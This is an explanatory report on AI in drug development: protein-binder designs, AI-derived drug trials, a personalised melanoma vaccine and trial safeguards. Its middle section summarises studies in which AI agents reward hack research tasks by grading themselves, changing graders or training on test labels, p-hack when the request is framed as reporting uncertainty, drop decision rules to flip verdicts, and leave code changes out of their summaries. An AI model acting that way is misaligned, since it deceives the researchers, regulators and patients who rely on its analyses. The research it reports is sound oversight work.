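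Of 322 designs, 35 bound their targets (10.9%). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target. Of the 35 binders, 18 were for the protein IL-17A and only one was for TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). OpenAI's models did better when they started from antibodies that already worked. When they redesigned pieces of five antibody drugs, 66% of the new versions still bound.

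Neither experiment tested a treatment. A protein can bind to a part of its target that doesn't matter, or to healthy tissue as well. The body may destroy it within minutes, or it may never reach the tumour. oaoage notes that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, also explains that searching for a molecule that binds addresses only some of what a drug needs.

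Even a drug that blocks its target in patients can fail to help them. Bevacizumab blocks the protein VEGF-A, but it did not lengthen the lives of women with breast cancer. Eight of OpenAI's designs bound the same protein. Binding is a better sign when researchers already know that blocking the target can help patients. Five approved drugs work by blocking TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, and 12 of Claude's 150 designs for it bound. A new TNFα binder would still have to reach the right place safely.

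### The record in patients

Rentosertib has the best-known trial result of any AI-designed drug. Its phase 2a trial in China randomly assigned 71 adults with pulmonary fibrosis to four groups of roughly equal size. Three groups took the drug for up to 12 weeks, at 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day or 60 milligrams once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. Patients could stay on their usual medicines. The trial was meant mainly to test safety, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that patients tolerated the drug, with rare cases of liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

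The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 60-milligram group and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Blood markers of scarring fell. Treatments for this disease usually aim to slow the loss of lung capacity, so a gain would be impressive if larger trials confirmed it.

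But each group had only about 18 patients. If the drug did nothing, the best of three dose groups would still beat the placebo group three times out of four, though usually by less than this. Sixteen patients also withdrew, according to *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet DeepTech. Suppose a group of 18 has no average change, but four patients who each lost 300 millilitres drop out. The remaining 14 would show an average gain of 86 millilitres. There is no sign that researchers averaged only the remaining patients here, but the example shows how little a trial of this size can establish.

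The phase 3 trial should be more informative, with a planned enrolment of 320 patients. The first patient received the drug on 9 September. Lung capacity is a surrogate measure, so deaths and hospital stays in this trial will matter too.

Other programmes have gone less well. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). In September 2024, Recursion reported mid-stage trial results for a drug to treat a condition of the brain's blood vessels. According to Fortune (2025), the drug was safe but there was little evidence that it worked.

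Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib is the clearest phase 3 success, if it counts as an AI drug. In June 2026 it beat an approved rival in a direct comparison. IntuitionLabs traces it to physics-based computer modelling that began around 2016, against a target that other researchers had already validated, so some people don't call it an AI discovery. Counts of AI-designed drugs also depend on the definition used. One estimate put more than 173 programmes in clinical development in early 2026, but IntuitionLabs warns against treating the figure as authoritative because its publisher used its own definition.

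AI-discovered drugs have tended to pass phase 1 more often than conventional ones, though Bilodeau adds that the advantage may not last in later trials. Jayanth, introducing an early count in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, hoped that AI would improve results in phases 2 and 3 too. The 2026 review found little sign of this so far and calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". According to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), the review concluded that AI-derived drugs still get stuck in phase 2, where companies first have to show that a drug works.

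A higher pass rate in phase 1 may therefore not lead to more successful drugs. Suppose that of 100 ordinary drugs, 50 pass phase 1, 17 of those pass phase 2, and 10 of those pass phase 3. Now suppose AI raises the number that pass phase 1 to 80. If the extra 30 drugs are as likely to work as the others, about 16 drugs will pass phase 3. But if the extra drugs pass phase 1 only because they are too weak to harm anyone, they will all fail in phase 2, and only 10 drugs will pass phase 3, as before.

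The results so far come mostly from older systems. Zasocitinib took about ten years to get from the first modelling to its phase 3 result, and no protein that Claude or GPT-6.2 designed this year could have completed a phase 3 trial yet. The disappointing results show that earlier AI did not solve the problem of efficacy, but they are weaker evidence about what today's models will achieve.

### The melanoma vaccine

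Intismeran, a cancer vaccine that partly depends on machine learning, has already passed a phase 3 trial. Merck and Moderna are developing it and make it separately for each patient. They sequence the patient's tumour to find neoantigens, abnormal proteins that its mutations produce and healthy cells lack. According to Merck (2026), one dose carries mRNA instructions for up to 34 neoantigens and should train the immune system to attack cells that have them.

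The trial, INTerpath-001, enrolled 1,137 people after surgeons had completely removed their melanoma, a skin cancer. AJMC's *Moderna, Merck mRNA Cancer Vaccine Succeeds in Late-Stage Trial* (2026) reports that two-thirds got up to nine doses of the vaccine and about a year of the immunotherapy pembrolizumab. The others got pembrolizumab without the vaccine. Neither patients nor doctors were told who was getting the vaccine.

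On 19 August the companies announced that the trial had met its primary endpoint, recurrence-free survival, which is the time until the melanoma returns or the patient dies. AIM at Melanoma's *Positive Phase 3 Results for Personalized mRNA Therapy in Melanoma* reproduces their statement. The vaccine also lengthened the time until the cancer spread to a distant part of the body or the patient died, a secondary endpoint that is closer to what kills people with melanoma. Moderna's chief executive, Bancel (2026), wrote in *IR Insights* that the companies were still following patients for overall survival.

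The announcement did not give the size of the benefit, but an earlier phase 2 trial suggests that it could be substantial. After five years, the vaccine had reduced the rate of recurrence or death by 49%, according to OncLive (2026), although the confidence interval ran from 11% to 71%. The phase 3 result came from a planned interim analysis, and successful early results tend to exaggerate a benefit. A delay in recurrence also does not guarantee a longer life, as the trial of pembrolizumab after lung cancer surgery showed. Still, a patient whose recurrence is delayed avoids further treatment during that time, which is a benefit even if she does not live longer.

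AI plays a limited part in this treatment. Machine learning helps rank the neoantigens by their predicted likelihood of provoking a useful immune response, which is a proxy for the response itself. The vaccine can tolerate many wrong predictions because it contains so many neoantigens. For example, if each has only a 10% chance of provoking a useful response and the chances are independent, a vaccine with 34 has a 97% chance of including at least one that does. A drug aimed at a single target has no others to compensate if the prediction about that target is wrong.

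DeepTech points out that no group in the trial got a vaccine with neoantigens chosen without machine learning. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from the algorithm. The algorithm might have made a large difference, or a simpler ranking might have worked as well. Bancel's statement credits mRNA technology and the work of the company's teams, and does not mention AI.

### What the AI controls today

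All of these systems control only the treatment, and often just part of it. Insilico's AI chose the target as well as the molecule, but people ran the trials. In the melanoma trial, the algorithm helped choose a different set of neoantigens for each patient, but the protocol stayed the same.

Claude had the most freedom, since no human took part in design decisions once a campaign had begun. But people had chosen the targets, and they ordered the proteins and interpreted the results afterwards. They also shuffled the designs before sending them to the laboratories, and did not tell the laboratories which model had made each design or how the model had ranked it. Claude had no way to change a binding measurement, although it could exploit a flaw in the structure scores.

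Companies are also starting to use AI in later steps. DeepTech reports that the FDA has received over 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016, and that the AI can be used to choose doses and analyse endpoints.

### Does intelligence limit cures?

If slow trials are the main obstacle to new cures, better AI will help less than its makers hope. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that trials will get much faster as AI designs better drugs, and might take a year.

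Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, argues that Amodei confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Companies still have to recruit patients and wait for side effects to appear, however promising the drug is. Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests in rats are so good at predicting which drugs will strengthen bones that about 84% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with an average of 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

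A larger effect shortens a drug's trial, though Teslo is right that confidence in the drug does not. In the earlier example of a lung cancer trial, half the control patients die within 12 months. If the drug's hazard ratio is 0.8, the trial needs about 630 deaths to detect the benefit, and 800 patients would reach that number about 30 months after enrolling. If AI found a drug with a ratio of 0.4, about 37 deaths would be enough, and 100 patients would reach that number in a year. Amodei's estimate is therefore plausible for a very effective drug against a cancer that kills quickly, not counting the time it takes to enrol patients.

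Such a small trial could easily miss rare harms. If the drug killed one patient in 500, a trial with 50 treated patients would have only about a 10% chance of including even one such death. Doctors might reasonably accept that risk for a drug that more than halves the death rate, but not for a drug that healthy people would take for decades.

The argument about data seems stronger. Teslo notes that companies train most drug-design AI on laboratory and animal results, which only roughly predict what will happen in people. A Timmerman Report article by the same team as the 2026 review makes a similar argument, that AlphaFold, the AI that predicts protein structures, succeeded on a problem with unusually suitable data, and that the data are much worse for most of the questions that determine whether a drug helps patients. A more intelligent system might get more out of poor data, or choose better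 experiments, but it cannot learn from measurements that nobody has made.

Teslo therefore wants more small, early trials in people, and points to Australia, where most such trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. Trials there can begin giving patients a drug about twice as fast as in the United States. If companies used the results to correct their scores, generators would also have fewer errors to exploit.

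Teslo's other proposal, to validate more surrogate endpoints, carries more risk. Companies already put more money into diseases where trials are quick. In a 2015 study that Teslo cites, private research spending was 112% higher for blood cancers than for solid tumours. The FDA had accepted short-term surrogates for about 92% of its blood cancer approvals and about half of those for solid tumours. AI companies would have the same reason to concentrate on diseases with quick surrogates, where a drug that doesn't lengthen life can also win approval more easily.

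## Do AI agents bend the evidence when they run and report analyses?

An AI system that only designs molecules cannot change the result of the trial that tests them, but it could if the company also let it analyse the data and write the report. The company would probably use an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by running code, reading files and reacting to what it finds. In experiments, agents have often gamed open-ended research tasks without being asked to. Some refused when openly asked to produce a significant result from data, but searched for one when the request sounded more respectable. None of these experiments involved a regulated drug trial.

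An agent can report something false because it made a mistake, such as using the wrong cut-off date and losing some patients. It can also report something false because a user asked for a particular answer. In reward hacking, the agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, without being told to. Any of these could mislead doctors, but they need different remedies.

### Research tasks with a pass mark

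In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 38 research tasks. In their first experiment, each model had one session of up to an hour on each task. The prompt set a pass mark as the goal and neither allowed nor forbade cheating. The model could run the scoring program and revise its work during the session. An evaluator then read the full record of the session and the results of automatic checks for whether the model had opened a file of hidden answers, changed the grading program or written the expected answer straight into its code.

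The models cheated in 105 sessions, and every model cheated on at least three tasks. The cheating rate was 30.5% on the 20 open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on the 18 narrowly specified ones.

The gap probably reflects who measures the results. In a narrow task, the model might have to write a program that performs a fixed calculation faster. The grader runs the program, checks its output and times it, so the easiest way to score well is usually to write a faster program. In an open-ended task, the model may have to choose a method, test it and report how well it worked, and a false claim in the report may be hard to detect from the code. On a task called certify_model, every model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. On another, models trained a text classifier on the test set's labels, so its test score couldn't show how well it would classify new text.

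Huang and colleagues found that task type explained much more of the variation than model choice. Designing a protein for an outside laboratory to measure is closer to a narrow task, while analysing a trial and writing it up is closer to an open-ended one. The good behaviour of today's drug-design systems is therefore weak evidence that an agent would behave well when analysing and reporting a trial.

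The team chose tasks with loose scoring rules, so the 30.5% figure does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary research. How much an agent is to blame for grading itself is also debatable if the task leaves room for it, but the resulting grade is of little use either way.

The team could identify when the cheating began in 51 sessions, and the median starting point was 71% of the way through. In 27 of these sessions, the agent had just come across an opportunity to cheat, such as exposed answers or a lenient scoring rule. In the other 24, the idea appeared in the agent's own recorded reasoning. A supervisor who watched only the first half of such a session would usually have seen no cheating.

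It is less clear whether the problem is growing. MIRI reports that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. The software company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tests, gave a similar result, except for Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long programming tasks, found less reward hacking among more capable models. The choice of tasks may explain some of this disagreement, since a model that behaves well on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions.

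Asking models to avoid shortcuts, even for the sake of medical research, has not reliably prevented reward hacking. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 80% of attempts with an ordinary prompt. When METR told the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. In a separate prompt, METR said that Stanford researchers would use the code to build models for combating Alzheimer's disease, and asked the model not to take shortcuts. The rate was still 70%. The differences between prompts may be partly due to chance, and newer models may respond better.

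Most of this evidence comes from tests, but MIRI also cites Transluce, another evaluator, which analyzed real programming sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. That is far below 30.5%, but a company that ran 1,000 analyses a year at this rate would have about 20 such cases.

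### Which requests produce p-hacking?

P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a statistically significant result. Human researchers do something similar when they switch a trial's outcomes after seeing the data. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents for p-hacking in 640 sessions. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, summarise the results and add their own experiment.

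Asher's team gave the agents data from four published political science studies that had found no effect or almost none, so an agent that reported a large effect had probably created it through its choice of analysis. The prompts presented the research in two ways and applied four levels of pressure to find a significant result.

The agents' estimates stayed stable with ordinary prompts and when the prompt openly asked for significant results, which the agents refused to supply, calling it scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the search for such results as a way to report uncertainty, the agents systematically tried different versions of the statistical model and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was larger for studies whose design left analysts more choices.

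This wording probably works because honest statisticians also try many analyses, to see how much the answer depends on them. Suppose ten reasonable analyses of a drug's effect on survival give estimates from one month lost to two months gained. Reporting the whole range is good practice, while reporting only the two-month gain is p-hacking. The request to run all ten may look the same in both cases. An agent that refused every such request could not help careful researchers make this check. An employee could also write the harmful version without meaning to cheat.

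In their own experiment, Balani and Panda gave a language model a fixed table of results and asked what the results showed. They wrote four tables, which described a real effect, an apparent effect with another explanation, a solid finding of no effect, and a study too small to show whether there was an effect. They combined each table with four different instructions, which were a neutral one and requests for honesty, brutal criticism, and the most persuasive positive interpretation. They collected 30 responses to each combination and used another AI model to judge whether each response's conclusion was correct.

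The model made the findings look better than they were in only five of the 480 responses. But when it was asked for brutal criticism of a real effect, it reached the wrong conclusion in 97% of responses because it dismissed good evidence as suspect. A company that told an AI reviewer to attack every result could therefore reject drugs that work.

The other large failure involved the study that was too small. When the prompt asked for a positive interpretation, the model usually declined to claim an effect, but all 30 responses overstated the evidence that there was no effect. With a neutral prompt, the model made this kind of misjudgement in one of 30 responses.

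In medicine, the same error could hide a drug's harm. If a trial with two equal groups records only 50 deaths and finds no difference, the drug could still raise the death rate by 70%. A report that the drug has no effect on survival would be wrong, even if nobody had altered a number or asked the agent to make the drug look safe.

### One dataset, many answers

Agents can also reach opposite conclusions without a trick in the prompt, because most datasets allow several reasonable analyses. Human analysts have the same problem. In one study, 29 teams used the same records to test whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

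Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this kind of study with AI analysts. They used the football data, an American election survey and a randomised trial by METR on whether AI tools slow programmers down. The researchers fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but each AI analyst chose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to use. An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as made-up results. The auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

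Even the approved runs disagreed widely. The election survey question was whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that more closely match their stated ideology. Some sound analyses found a positive relationship and others a negative one.

The team also gave the analysts five personas. One prompt called the hypothesis implausible, one was neutral and one called it plausible. A fourth told the analyst to look for supporting results within conventional practice, and a fifth encouraged it to p-hack. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the p-hacking prompt than with the prompt that called the hypothesis implausible, by 34 percentage points in the election survey and 66 points in the randomised trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference than telling the analyst to look for support.

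The result for the randomised trial is the most worrying for medicine, because even after randomisation an analyst can choose which records to exclude or how to handle missing values.

The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the p-hacking persona and 23% of the neutral ones, so it detected some of the bias. But the persona still shifted the conclusions of the runs the auditor approved, probably because each choice could be defensible on its own. The auditor was also the same model as one of the analysts, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have missed some of the same problems that analyst did.

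These results seem to conflict with those of Asher's team, whose agents refused to look for significance when asked directly. Bertran and colleagues used four models from 2025, which may have been more compliant, and worded their requests differently. The two experiments therefore do not show whether agents generally refuse or obey such requests.

AI agents make it cheap to run many analyses, which also makes it easier for people to cheat even when no agent bends the evidence. Suppose one in ten sound analyses of a trial's data would favour the drug. A company that runs 20 neutral agents separately and keeps the most favourable report has an 88% chance of getting at least one that favours the drug. Because the analysis behind that report is sound, an auditor who sees only that report may find no fault in it.

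*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a similar spread among 150 agents that analysed the same stock-exchange data. For each hypothesis, the researchers looked for the single choice that best explained the disagreement. For one hypothesis, that choice explained 95% of the variation. Written reviews by other AI systems barely changed the spread. The agents' answers converged after they saw the five highest-rated papers, but only because they imitated those papers.

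Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The range of their answers can also be too narrow, because the agents never considered some choices that human researchers had proposed.

### A new verdict on the same numbers

An agent can mislead readers even if its estimates do not change. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on data that 73 human teams had used to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 per team in a sample of the human teams. In all three groups, most estimates were compatible with no effect.

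When the prompt described a researcher who opposed immigration, the agents chose different methods, but their average estimates and verdicts did not shift. When instructed to select results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code reached a verdict in its favour in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates were essentially unchanged. The other agent's verdicts did not flip in this way under the same instruction, so the effect may depend on the model.

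Claude Code left out the rule for deciding whether the evidence supported the hypothesis, rather than adopting a weaker one. Suppose an analyst decides beforehand that the hypothesis holds only if at least four of six outcomes show a significant effect, and only two do. The hypothesis fails under that rule, but an agent that leaves the rule out can describe the two significant outcomes at length and conclude that the evidence supports the hypothesis. Every number in the report is correct, so someone who repeated the calculations would find nothing wrong.

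The same thing could happen in a cancer trial. If the protocol counts only overall survival as success, a report could omit that rule, describe how much the drug delayed tumour growth and conclude that the treatment works. A reader can catch this by comparing the conclusion with the primary endpoint in the protocol.

Human analysts do not follow strict rules either. Among the 73 teams, the share of tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. Bertran and colleagues cite the original study as finding no strong link between the teams' political views and their results, while Alizadeh and colleagues cite a later re-analysis that did find one. If the re-analysis is right, agents may have one advantage over people, because a user's stated opinion changed the agents' results less than analysts' own opinions change theirs.

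### The nearest medical evidence

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on records from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The records cover 12 years of injection treatment for 7,802 eyes with a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Doctors had already published an analysis of the same records, so the researchers could compare the agent's results with it.

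In nine of the 27 runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, and in the last nine it received a detailed plan. Some of its work was reliable. Nearly all runs agreed on the median times to gaining or losing good vision, and the agent usually copied numbers correctly from its calculations into its text.

The same mistakes also recurred across runs. When the agent wrote its own plan, most runs lost the same 184 of 5,978 eyes because the code excluded eyes with values exactly on a cut-off. A company that ran the analysis three times and got the same answer would have been wrongly reassured. A well-written plan did not guarantee correct code either, and two of the best plans led to some of the worst results.

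The detailed plan fixed the lost eyes in almost every completed run, but it led to another error. Although the plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of one statistical model and an explanation of why, the agent repeatedly put it in. Doctors decide on further injections partly by how an eye is doing, so adjusting for the number of injections can distort the link between an eye's condition at the start and its later vision. The published hazard ratio for this link was 1.43, but four of the eight completed runs produced estimates between 1.22 and 1.26.

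These look like honest mistakes. The agent had no pass mark to reach, and the wrong ratios made the link appear weaker. It also does not seem to have adjusted its results to match a known answer. When asked about the published study in separate sessions without the data, Claude could recall that the group contained 5,978 eyes, but in the analyses it reported the 5,794 that its own code had produced.

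The agent was less open about one failure. When its program crashed, it ran a corrected version and did not mention the change in its summary. Nothing suggests that it chose the new version to make a drug look better, but a reader who checked the summary against the original program would have used the wrong version.

The reviewers found eight of the 17 written summaries fully satisfactory, seven with minor problems and two with errors that could matter to doctors. In one, the agent concluded that the drug aflibercept was better at helping patients reach good vision, although the published analysis had found no difference. In the other, it reported that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. An error in the code caused this result, which the agent called paradoxical but did not go back to check.

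The published analysis was an imperfect standard because some of its statistical assumptions did not hold. None of the agent's original runs tested those assumptions. When the researchers later asked for such checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. A busy doctor without statistical training might not notice when the agent leaves them out.

In drug development, an early mistake can affect many later steps. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), a report in the trade publication BioPharma Dive, describes a chemistry agent that made a small error while checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts, then carried on. Mukherjee asks what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

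This matters more for agents than for a chatbot that answers one question, because an agent takes many steps and can make an error at any of them. If an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it has about a 61% chance of completing them all without an error. Suppose one of its errors is to record a molecule as harmless to the liver. Given that record, the agent could reasonably skip the laboratory test that would have exposed the error, and then propose a trial that does not monitor the patients' livers closely.

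### Telling the causes apart

Any of the three causes could lead an agent to write the same code and report the same false result. Suppose an agent analyses the trial of the imaginary lung cancer pill and leaves out 20 treated patients who died early. It may have misread a date, the company may have asked for a favourable analysis, or the agent may have learned in training that significant results earn a higher score.

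Researchers can narrow down the cause by running the agent again under changed conditions.

| Change to the next run | If it was a mistake | If the agent obeyed a biased request | If it was reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the request neutral | It stays | It disappears | It stays |
| Swap the labels of the two groups | The same patients go missing | The exclusions now favour the other group | The exclusions now favour the other group |
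| Stop rewarding significance | It stays | It stays | It may disappear |

The last row is the least certain, because an agent that learned to hack in training may continue when nobody is scoring it. The causes can also overlap, as when an agent makes an honest mistake, notices that the mistake improved the result and leaves it in. Off-by-one errors like the one in the eye study would favour the drug about half the time, and an agent that corrected only the unfavourable ones would produce biased reports without introducing an error on purpose.

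By this standard, only the experiment by Huang and colleagues and the cases that MIRI collected are good evidence of unprompted reward hacking. In the other experiments, the agents were mostly following instructions when they p-hacked. That makes the agents less suspect, but a company that earns money only when the drug passes has an incentive to give such instructions.

### What changes in a regulated trial

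In a trial meant to support approval, the company writes a statistical analysis plan before anyone knows which group did better. For the primary endpoint, the plan normally names one group of patients to analyze, one statistical test and one set of censoring rules, which would settle most of the choices that divided the AI analysts. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate but not the whole analysis, so their 66-point gap probably overstates how far a prompt could move the primary result of a well-run trial.

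The FDA can also recompute the result from the data on individual patients, so an agent that dropped 184 patients would face a risk of discovery that it would not face with an ordinary journal article. None of the experiments included a regulator or a statistician whose job depended on the answer.

A fixed plan helps only if the agent follows it. In the eye study, which is the best evidence on this point, the agent ignored an explicit instruction in several runs. But the researchers tested only one model on one dataset of records from ordinary care, and they did not measure how often human analysts would have made comparable mistakes with the same plan.

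Plans also leave gaps. They may not specify what to do with a scan taken two weeks late or a patient whose date of death is uncertain. Bertran and colleagues suggest giving a published plan to many AI analysts, because any disagreement would show where the plan is vague. A company could do this before the trial begins, using invented data.

We can learn even less from the experiments about the work that comes before the analysis. An agent that reads the scans or decides why a patient left the trial can change the data to which the plan is applied. No agent in these studies had that job. The studies also did not test whether an agent would behave differently over a trial lasting several years, with thousands of small decisions, than it does in an hour-long session.

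Agents have the most freedom in early research, which often has no fixed plan. Suppose a company uses them to analyse animal experiments, and their favourable reports let more useless drugs into trials, so that 5% of the drugs tested in patients work instead of 10%. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of 1,000 drugs, the share of passes that are false would rise from about 22% to about 37%, even if the trials were run honestly.

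## Which safeguards stop which failures?

Most safeguards in drug trials protect against luck, bias or altered data, and they work whether a person or an AI caused the problem. They are much less effective at catching a drug that improves a flawed endpoint in an honestly run trial. Researchers have to measure something else to catch such a drug, usually survival. Developers can also try to build an AI that is less likely to propose one, but most methods for doing so rest on theory or on experiments outside medicine.

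### Safeguards in the trial

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and a fixed analysis plan | Switched outcomes and p-hacking, if someone compares the report with the plan | A bad plan that everyone follows |
| A defined estimand | Convenient rules, chosen afterwards, for patients who stop treatment | Patients who disappear altogether |
| Blinded central review | Biased reading of scans | Patients who drop out because they know their treatment |
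| Independent monitoring committee | A trial that continues despite clear harm | Harms that are rare or appear late |
| Survival endpoint | Drugs that improve only a surrogate | A weak control arm; unrepresentative patients |
| Second trial of a different design | Luck, and flaws peculiar to the first trial | Flaws that both trials share |
| Follow-up after approval | Lasting use of a drug that does not work | Harm to patients who take it in the meantime |

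Registration means publishing the main features of a trial, including its primary endpoint, before the trial starts. Under two international checklists, SPIRIT 2025 for protocols and CONSORT 2025 for reports, researchers should say where readers can find the registration, the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. Under CONSORT, they should also declare and explain any outcome or analysis they added later.

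Some evidence suggests that registration changes results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, around when registration began, found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Other things changed over those decades, such as the treatment that control patients received, so registration may explain only part of the drop. Checklists also need someone to enforce them. The five journals in the COMPare study had all endorsed an earlier version of CONSORT, yet 58 of their 67 trials had discrepancies. Registration also does not fix a weak control arm in a trial planned by an AI.

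An estimand is a precise definition of the effect that a trial sets out to measure. Under ICH E9(R1), a statistical guideline that American and European regulators use, it covers the treatment, the patients, the outcome and the way of summarising it. Researchers must also say how they will handle events such as patients stopping the drug early. In the earlier example of a useless drug, side effects made 20 treated patients stop taking it when their cancer was about to progress. If the company counts these patients as failures, or keeps scanning them after they stop the drug, the false benefit disappears. If it instead estimates what would have happened had nobody stopped, and does so by censoring these patients, the drug appears to work.

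The company can still choose the flattering definition, but it must do so openly and in advance, so a regulator can object. There seems to be no direct evidence of how many misleading results the framework has prevented.

Blinded central review may address a fairly small problem, since it rarely changed the conclusion in the trials that Brown and colleagues compared. By contrast, a monitoring committee's review of early death counts in CAST led the investigators to stop giving patients two of the heart-rhythm drugs. If an AI helps to run a trial, the committee should also withhold the interim results from the AI, because it might otherwise recommend stopping when the results happen to look good.

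Follow-up after approval can reveal harms that are too rare for a trial to find. If a drug kills one patient in 5,000 and 50,000 people take it each year, about ten of them will die from it. But doctors may not notice ten extra deaths among people who were already very ill, because there is no control arm for comparison.

### Would a company test a drug it knew to be useless?

A second trial does more than catch lucky drugs. It also makes testing a useless drug less profitable. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, treat a trial as a bet that a company makes with private information about its drug. If the company knows that the drug is useless, the trial is still worth running when

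false-positive rate × profit from approval > cost of the trial.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion and a useless drug passes 2.5% of the time. The expected payoff from testing the drug is $25 million, so the company gains $15 million on average. If the regulator requires two independent passes, the drug's chance of approval falls to 0.0625% and the expected payoff falls to about $0.6 million, which is less than the cost of the first trial.

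Such bluffing could fill the market with useless drugs. In an example from Bates and colleagues, useless drugs pass trials 5% of the time, effective drugs pass 80% of the time, and there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one. If approval brings a profit of $1 billion, companies test all the drugs, and 56% of those approved are useless. If approval brings only $100 million, a company loses money by testing a drug it knows to be useless, so every approved drug works.

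The paper then applies the argument to the FDA, using a cost of $50 million for the final stage of testing. Requiring two significant trials makes bluffing unprofitable for any drug worth less than about $80 billion. Requiring one, at the usual threshold, does so only for drugs worth less than $2 billion, and the FDA has now made one trial its default. The agency also asks for confirmatory evidence, so its real standard is higher than one trial alone. But it has occasionally accepted less, as when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. If a pass in either of two trials were always enough, a useless drug would have nearly a 5% chance of approval, and bluffing would be profitable for any drug worth more than about $1 billion.

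The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers who refuse to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which make seeking approval for a useless drug less attractive. It also assumes that the company knows its drug is useless. Companies seldom know this, but Bates and colleagues point out that companies have an almost endless supply of abandoned candidates to try. An AI that proposed molecules cheaply would add to that supply.

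### When both trials share a flaw

Multiplying 2.5% by 2.5% is correct only if the two passes are independent. The drug described earlier, which hides a tumour protein without treating the cancer, has an 80% chance of passing each trial that uses the protein as its endpoint. Its chance of passing two is 64%, so the expected payoff is $640 million for at most $20 million of testing. Requiring a third identical trial would still leave an expected payoff of $512 million.

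This drug really does have the effect that the trial measured, so statistically it is not a false positive. The two-trial rule deters companies from testing drugs that do nothing, but it still leaves them a large reward for developing drugs that exploit the endpoint.

A second trial that measures survival removes most of the reward. The drug would pass it only by luck, so after passing the first trial, the company could expect $25 million from running the second. If the survival trial costs $30 million, the company will not run it, and so has no reason to run the first. If it costs $10 million, the company still expects a small profit, since the expected payoff from both trials is $20 million and the expected cost is $18 million. A different endpoint helps most when the regulator also sets a strict threshold for it.

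The FDA similarly warns in its June 2026 draft on evidence of effectiveness that exact replications may share any bias in the design. It says two different trials may be more persuasive because an unrecognised flaw is less likely to affect both. One of its examples pairs a trial showing improved symptoms with another showing longer survival in sicker patients.

The draft also lets companies support a single trial with other kinds of evidence, and this evidence can share the trial's flaw too. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists trials of approved drugs from the same class among the options. Suppose a new PI3K inhibitor delays tumour growth, and the company points to older drugs in the class that did the same. Regulators would then have several trials showing delayed tumour growth but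 none showing that patients live longer.

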